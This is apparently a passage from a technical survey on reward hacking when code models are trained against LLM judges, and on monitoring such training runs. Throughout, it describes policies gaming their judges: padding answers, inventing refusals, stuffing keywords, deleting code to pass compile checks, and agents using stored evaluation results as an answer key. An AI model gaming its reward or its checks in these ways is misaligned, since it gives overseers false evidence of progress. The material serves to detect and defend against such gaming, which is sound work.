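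Rubric scores might also become less useful for training as the policy improves. Gerek and colleagues compared patches from fifteen systems and found that the weakest system's passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than its failing ones. For the strongest system, the difference was only 0.062. Faulty tests may explain part of the smaller difference, since some of the strongest system's failing patches could be correct. The rest would fit the pattern in *CodeJudgeBench*, where judges were less accurate on a stronger model's programs.

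## Can the judge's own scores show that training worked?

Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so the training judge's scores usually rise whether or not the answers improve. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, every policy ended up with almost the highest possible score from the judge it had trained against, even policies whose scores from the gold judge were falling. A developer looking only at the training judge's scores couldn't have told the good runs from the bad ones, yet CCrepairBench used only its training judge to count genuine fixes.

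A judge's scores can also stay high when something other than reward hacking has damaged the policy's code. One example is the invalid programs that Fetanat found when repeating an earlier evaluation.

### An evaluation that changed when repeated

The evaluation compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions trained by GRPO, one rewarded by tests and the other by a strong judge. The original run saved 32 answers per problem from each model on 421 Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. For the repeat, Fetanat used the released checkpoints (saved copies of the trained models) to generate 128 new answers per problem on different hardware.

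A prompted Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers. Its prompt contained the problem, the reference code and the full answer, and required a reply of 1 or 0 with no reasoning. The judge's pass@32 score for the answers is the estimated chance that it approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers that don't parse, original → repeat | Judge's pass@32, original → repeat |
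|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.39 → 0.40 | 95.96 → 96.10 |
| Trained on tests | 0.42 → 63.04 | 95.72 → 92.70 |
| Trained on a judge | 0.42 → 66.90 | 96.67 → 93.95 |

In the repeat, about two thirds of the trained models' answers were not valid Python, but the judge's scores fell by only about three points. Most of the broken answers had an extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Answers cut off by a length limit tend to lack a closing bracket instead, but only one of the judge-trained model's 36,051 broken answers lacked one. All 128 of that model's answers were broken on 105 of the 421 problems.

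The judge approved 83.35% of the judge-trained model's answers that parsed and 60.56% of those that didn't. But so many answers were broken that they still made up 59.49% of its approvals. A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, approved only 30.4% of the broken answers, and its pass@32 fell by about 16 points between the runs. The larger judge's scores were therefore less useful for detecting the problem here, although this comparison covers only two judges from one model family.

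### How extra attempts hide the damage

The next table compares the base model with the judge-trained one on the repeat's answers, using three definitions of success.

| What counts as success | Base, pass@1 | Judge-trained, pass@1 | Base, pass@128 | Judge-trained, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 84.12 | 68.10 | 97.15 | 96.44 |
| Judge approves and the code parses | 83.92 | 27.59 | 97.15 | 66.51 |
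| Code passes the tests | 33.74 | 11.42 | 44.18 | 28.27 |

With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the damaged model 16 points below the base model. With 128 attempts, the gap was 0.71 points (406 problems against 409). The 95% confidence interval was −1.2 to 2.6, so by this measure the two models could be equally good. By the tests, the base model still solved far more problems, 186 against 119.

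The gap shrinks because a problem needs only one approval to count as solved. If the judge approves each answer to a problem independently with probability v, the chance of at least one approval in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-v)^k$$

If every answer to a problem is broken and the judge approves 60% of broken answers, the chance that it approves at least one is 60% with one attempt and 97% with four. Even a judge that approved only 5% of broken answers would have a 99.9% chance of approving at least one out of 128. The problem would then count as solved, although the policy had never solved it.

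Real verdicts on the same problem aren't independent, so the effect is somewhat weaker than the formula predicts. Fetanat measured it by adding an extra bracket to some of the base model's answers. With about 60% of the answers damaged, the judge's pass@32 fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%, while its pass@1 fell from 84.0% to 69.2%. When nearly every answer was damaged, the judge's pass@32 was still 91.9%, although no answer passed the tests. Pass@1 is therefore the better judge score to track.

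The middle row of the table shows the effect of a syntax gate, which ignores the judge's approval if the code doesn't parse. A gate like this changes what the policy learns when used in training, but only corrects the score when used in evaluation. It lowered the base model's pass@1 by 0.2 points and the judge-trained model's by 40.5. With 128 attempts, the gate reduced the number of problems the judge-trained model appeared to solve from 406 to 280, so on 126 problems the judge had approved only code that could not run.

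### What the incident can't establish

The tests in this evaluation were too harsh because the MBPP prompts didn't name the function that the tests would call, so correct programs that used a different name failed. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the base model solved 204 of the 257 MBPP problems within 128 attempts, compared with 32 before. By subtraction, it had already solved 154 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Much of the gap between the judge's scores and the test results therefore came from this fault. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all received the same prompts and code that doesn't parse fails whatever its function is called.

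The incident also isn't evidence that training on a judge damages a model. The model trained on tests was damaged almost as badly, and both trained models had written valid code in the original run, so the fault probably arose after training. Fetanat lists a corrupted checkpoint, a fault in loading the models and a changed chat template among the possible causes, but can't tell which is right. The project kept no checksums (short codes that show whether a file has changed) and no record of some of the original settings. Both checkpoints came from the same release process, so their failures are closer to one incident than two, and they don't show how common such failures are.

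Without the saved answers from the original run, the repeat would have looked like proof that GRPO had ruined both models. Fetanat recommends keeping the generated answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings and a checksum of every model file. Saved verdicts also let researchers check whether the judge has changed. When Fetanat resubmitted 1,280 of the base model's answers to the judge, 1,276 verdicts were the same.

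### Watching a training run

No single check would catch every failure described so far, but several cheap ones cover most of them.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that parse | Broken or empty code | Any bug in code that parses |
| Tests kept out of the reward | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Bugs on other inputs |
| Judge's pass rate plotted against accuracy | A judge that is getting easier to fool | Changes on problems without tests |
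| Reading approved answers | Padding, refusals and other visible tricks | Subtle bugs and rare tricks |
| Scores from an outside judge | Tricks that work only on the training judge | Mistakes that both judges accept |
| Saved answers, verdicts and settings | Whether the model, judge or set-up changed | Whether the answers are correct |

In Fetanat's incident, any threshold between 1% and 50% invalid answers would have separated the healthy runs from the damaged ones. The same threshold would not necessarily work for other training runs, since about a third of the answers from CodeScaler's policies were invalid early in training, and the policies then recovered. If the reward includes a compile check, a rising share of valid code is also weak evidence of correctness, since CCrepairBench's policy reached 97% by deleting code.

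Tests are more informative than the judge's scores, and a project without them could write some for a small sample of problems. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a gain of two points.

The program that runs the tests needs checking too. An earlier version of Fetanat's could load a HumanEval test without calling it, and so pass wrong programs. The corrected version passed all 421 reference solutions and rejected programs that returned nothing or forged the signal for a pass. But these checks couldn't reveal the missing function names, because the reference solutions already used the right ones. Reading a few of the failed answers probably would have revealed the problem.

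The policy must also have no access to the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that read earlier evaluation results stored in a workspace and used them as an answer key.

The test problems should also be new. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate desktop programs and web browsers. They trained some agents on fixed rules for success and others on a judge's scores, and used the rules to measure success for both groups. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the policy, the agents trained on the rules succeeded 56.2% of the time on the training tasks, compared with 48.9% for those trained on the judge. On new tasks, the rates were 30.2% and 31.6%. That difference is small enough to be noise, but the seven-point lead on training tasks clearly did not carry over.

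### Comparing the curves

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for reward hacking during training. Every 20 steps, the policy answers questions unlike those in its training data, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the answers. If the training judge were too generous by a fixed amount, its score curve would be higher than the stronger judge's but have the same shape, so a fixed bias can't explain one curve rising while the other falls.

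The comparison is more exact when the judge's scores are checked against tests instead of a stronger judge. If a judge consistently passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, a 20-point rise in the policy's accuracy raises the pass rate by 12 points. If the pass rate rises by 12 points but accuracy stays the same, the judge's error rates on this policy's programs must have changed.

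The gap between pass rate and accuracy also changes as the policy improves, so it is better to measure the false-positive rate directly, at regular intervals, on the programs that fail the tests.

Lyu and colleagues used a related measure in their mathematics experiments. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice. For each trick, they counted the wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted. They measured the rise in this count since the start of training, so that the judge's initial errors wouldn't count as hacking. They also trained a policy against a deliberately flawed judge that accepted every answer that lacked the required box around the result. The policy exploited this flaw from step 150. A developer could use a judge like this to test whether a monitoring system would detect the exploitation.

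### Reading the answers

Reading a modest random sample of approved answers is enough to find a common trick. If one approved answer in 20 contains the trick, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. Some tricks, such as the invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found, are obvious once somebody looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives the example of a system that automatically improved an agent's prompt. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the system made the agent begin every explanation with the same empty text full of those words.

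A judge can miss bugs that human raters catch. *DevBench* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with human scores for 450 code completions. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 completions, and Gemini's score was higher in 31 of those. The most common reason, in 19 cases, was plausible code with a subtle mistake, such as an off-by-one boundary or the wrong variable. The human raters had found these mistakes by reading the surrounding code.

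*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also examines programs that judges wrongly approved. In 37% of cases, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check for null values that the description explicitly required. In another 32%, it lacked the information to recognize that the solution needed particular objects or other code elements. A person who sees only the function could easily make the same mistake, so reviewers need access to the rest of the project.

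Programs on which the judge and the tests disagree are worth checking first. Wan and colleagues examined about 1,000 computer-use attempts, and an outside judge disagreed with the fixed rules on 71 of them. In a blind check, people sided with the judge more often than with the rules. A disagreement can therefore be due to a faulty test as well as a fooled judge. The missing function names in MBPP would have shown up as correct programs that the judge approved and the tests rejected.

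A judge may also be able to help find reward hacking. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such hacking in contest programming, GPT-5 had only one false positive on unambiguous problems and no known false negatives. According to *EvilGenie*, detection is probably much harder in large codebases, where other researchers have had less success.

### A second opinion from outside

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) checked their results with outside judges. Their policies learned to write instructions for practical tasks, such as cooking a stew or maintaining a turnstile, so their results are not evidence about code. The training judge was an 8B model that compared each answer with a reference procedure and accepted the answer only if it found no mistake serious enough to prevent success. After GRPO training, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same answers as the 8B model.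 The table shows how many percentage points each policy gained.

| Policy | Training judge | GPT 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

Scores from all three judges rose, so the policies probably improved. The outside judges' scores usually rose less. The judges don't share a scale, though, so the gap doesn't establish that about 4 of Qwen3-4B's 13 points came from overfitting to the training judge. Before training, the training judge accepted 30.3% of that policy's answers and Gemini accepted 15.7%. A judge with a smaller difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates will show a smaller gain from the same improvement. In relative terms, Gemini's acceptance rate for Qwen3-4B grew most, by 59% compared with the training judge's 44%. An outside score that stayed flat or fell would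 be a much clearer warning than one that rose more slowly.

One of the two outside judges, GPT 5, wasn't fully independent of the training judge. The training judge was trained on about 73,000 of GPT 5's verdicts and agreed with it on 90.5% of the examples that people had also labelled. Gemini is therefore the better check.

Both outside judges might also share the training judge's bias toward long answers. The main runs included a reward for staying close to the reference's length. Without it, Qwen3-8B's answers grew to 1.53 times the reference's length, and its gain under the training judge was 28.5 points instead of 10.1. Chang and colleagues report the outside judges' scores only for the main runs, so it is unclear whether those judges would also have scored the padded answers higher. A plot of average answer length would easily have revealed the padding.

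An outside judge's accuracy also needs measuring on fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge's output matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, its output matched 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Why agreement among judges is weaker than a test

Adding more outside judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of programs are correct and every judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3. A program that one judge approves has a 43% chance of being correct. If three judges approve it, the chance rises to 87% if their errors are independent, but stays at 43% if they always make the same errors.

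Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The task was to pick the better of two answers to general questions. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93% each, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors.

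The estimate measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. A majority of those three judges was right 93.3% of the time, more often than a mixed panel of eleven that was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. For monitoring, three approvals from strong judges should therefore count as little more than one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on about 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagree about such sentences, so the figures may not apply to code, where correctness is usually clearer. But Zhou's experiments suggest that code judges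 share mistakes too.

A test can miss a bug if nobody chose an input that triggers it, but its result doesn't depend on how plausible the code looks. Three judges might all approve the program with the remainder bug, but a single test with a negative odd number would still prove it wrong.
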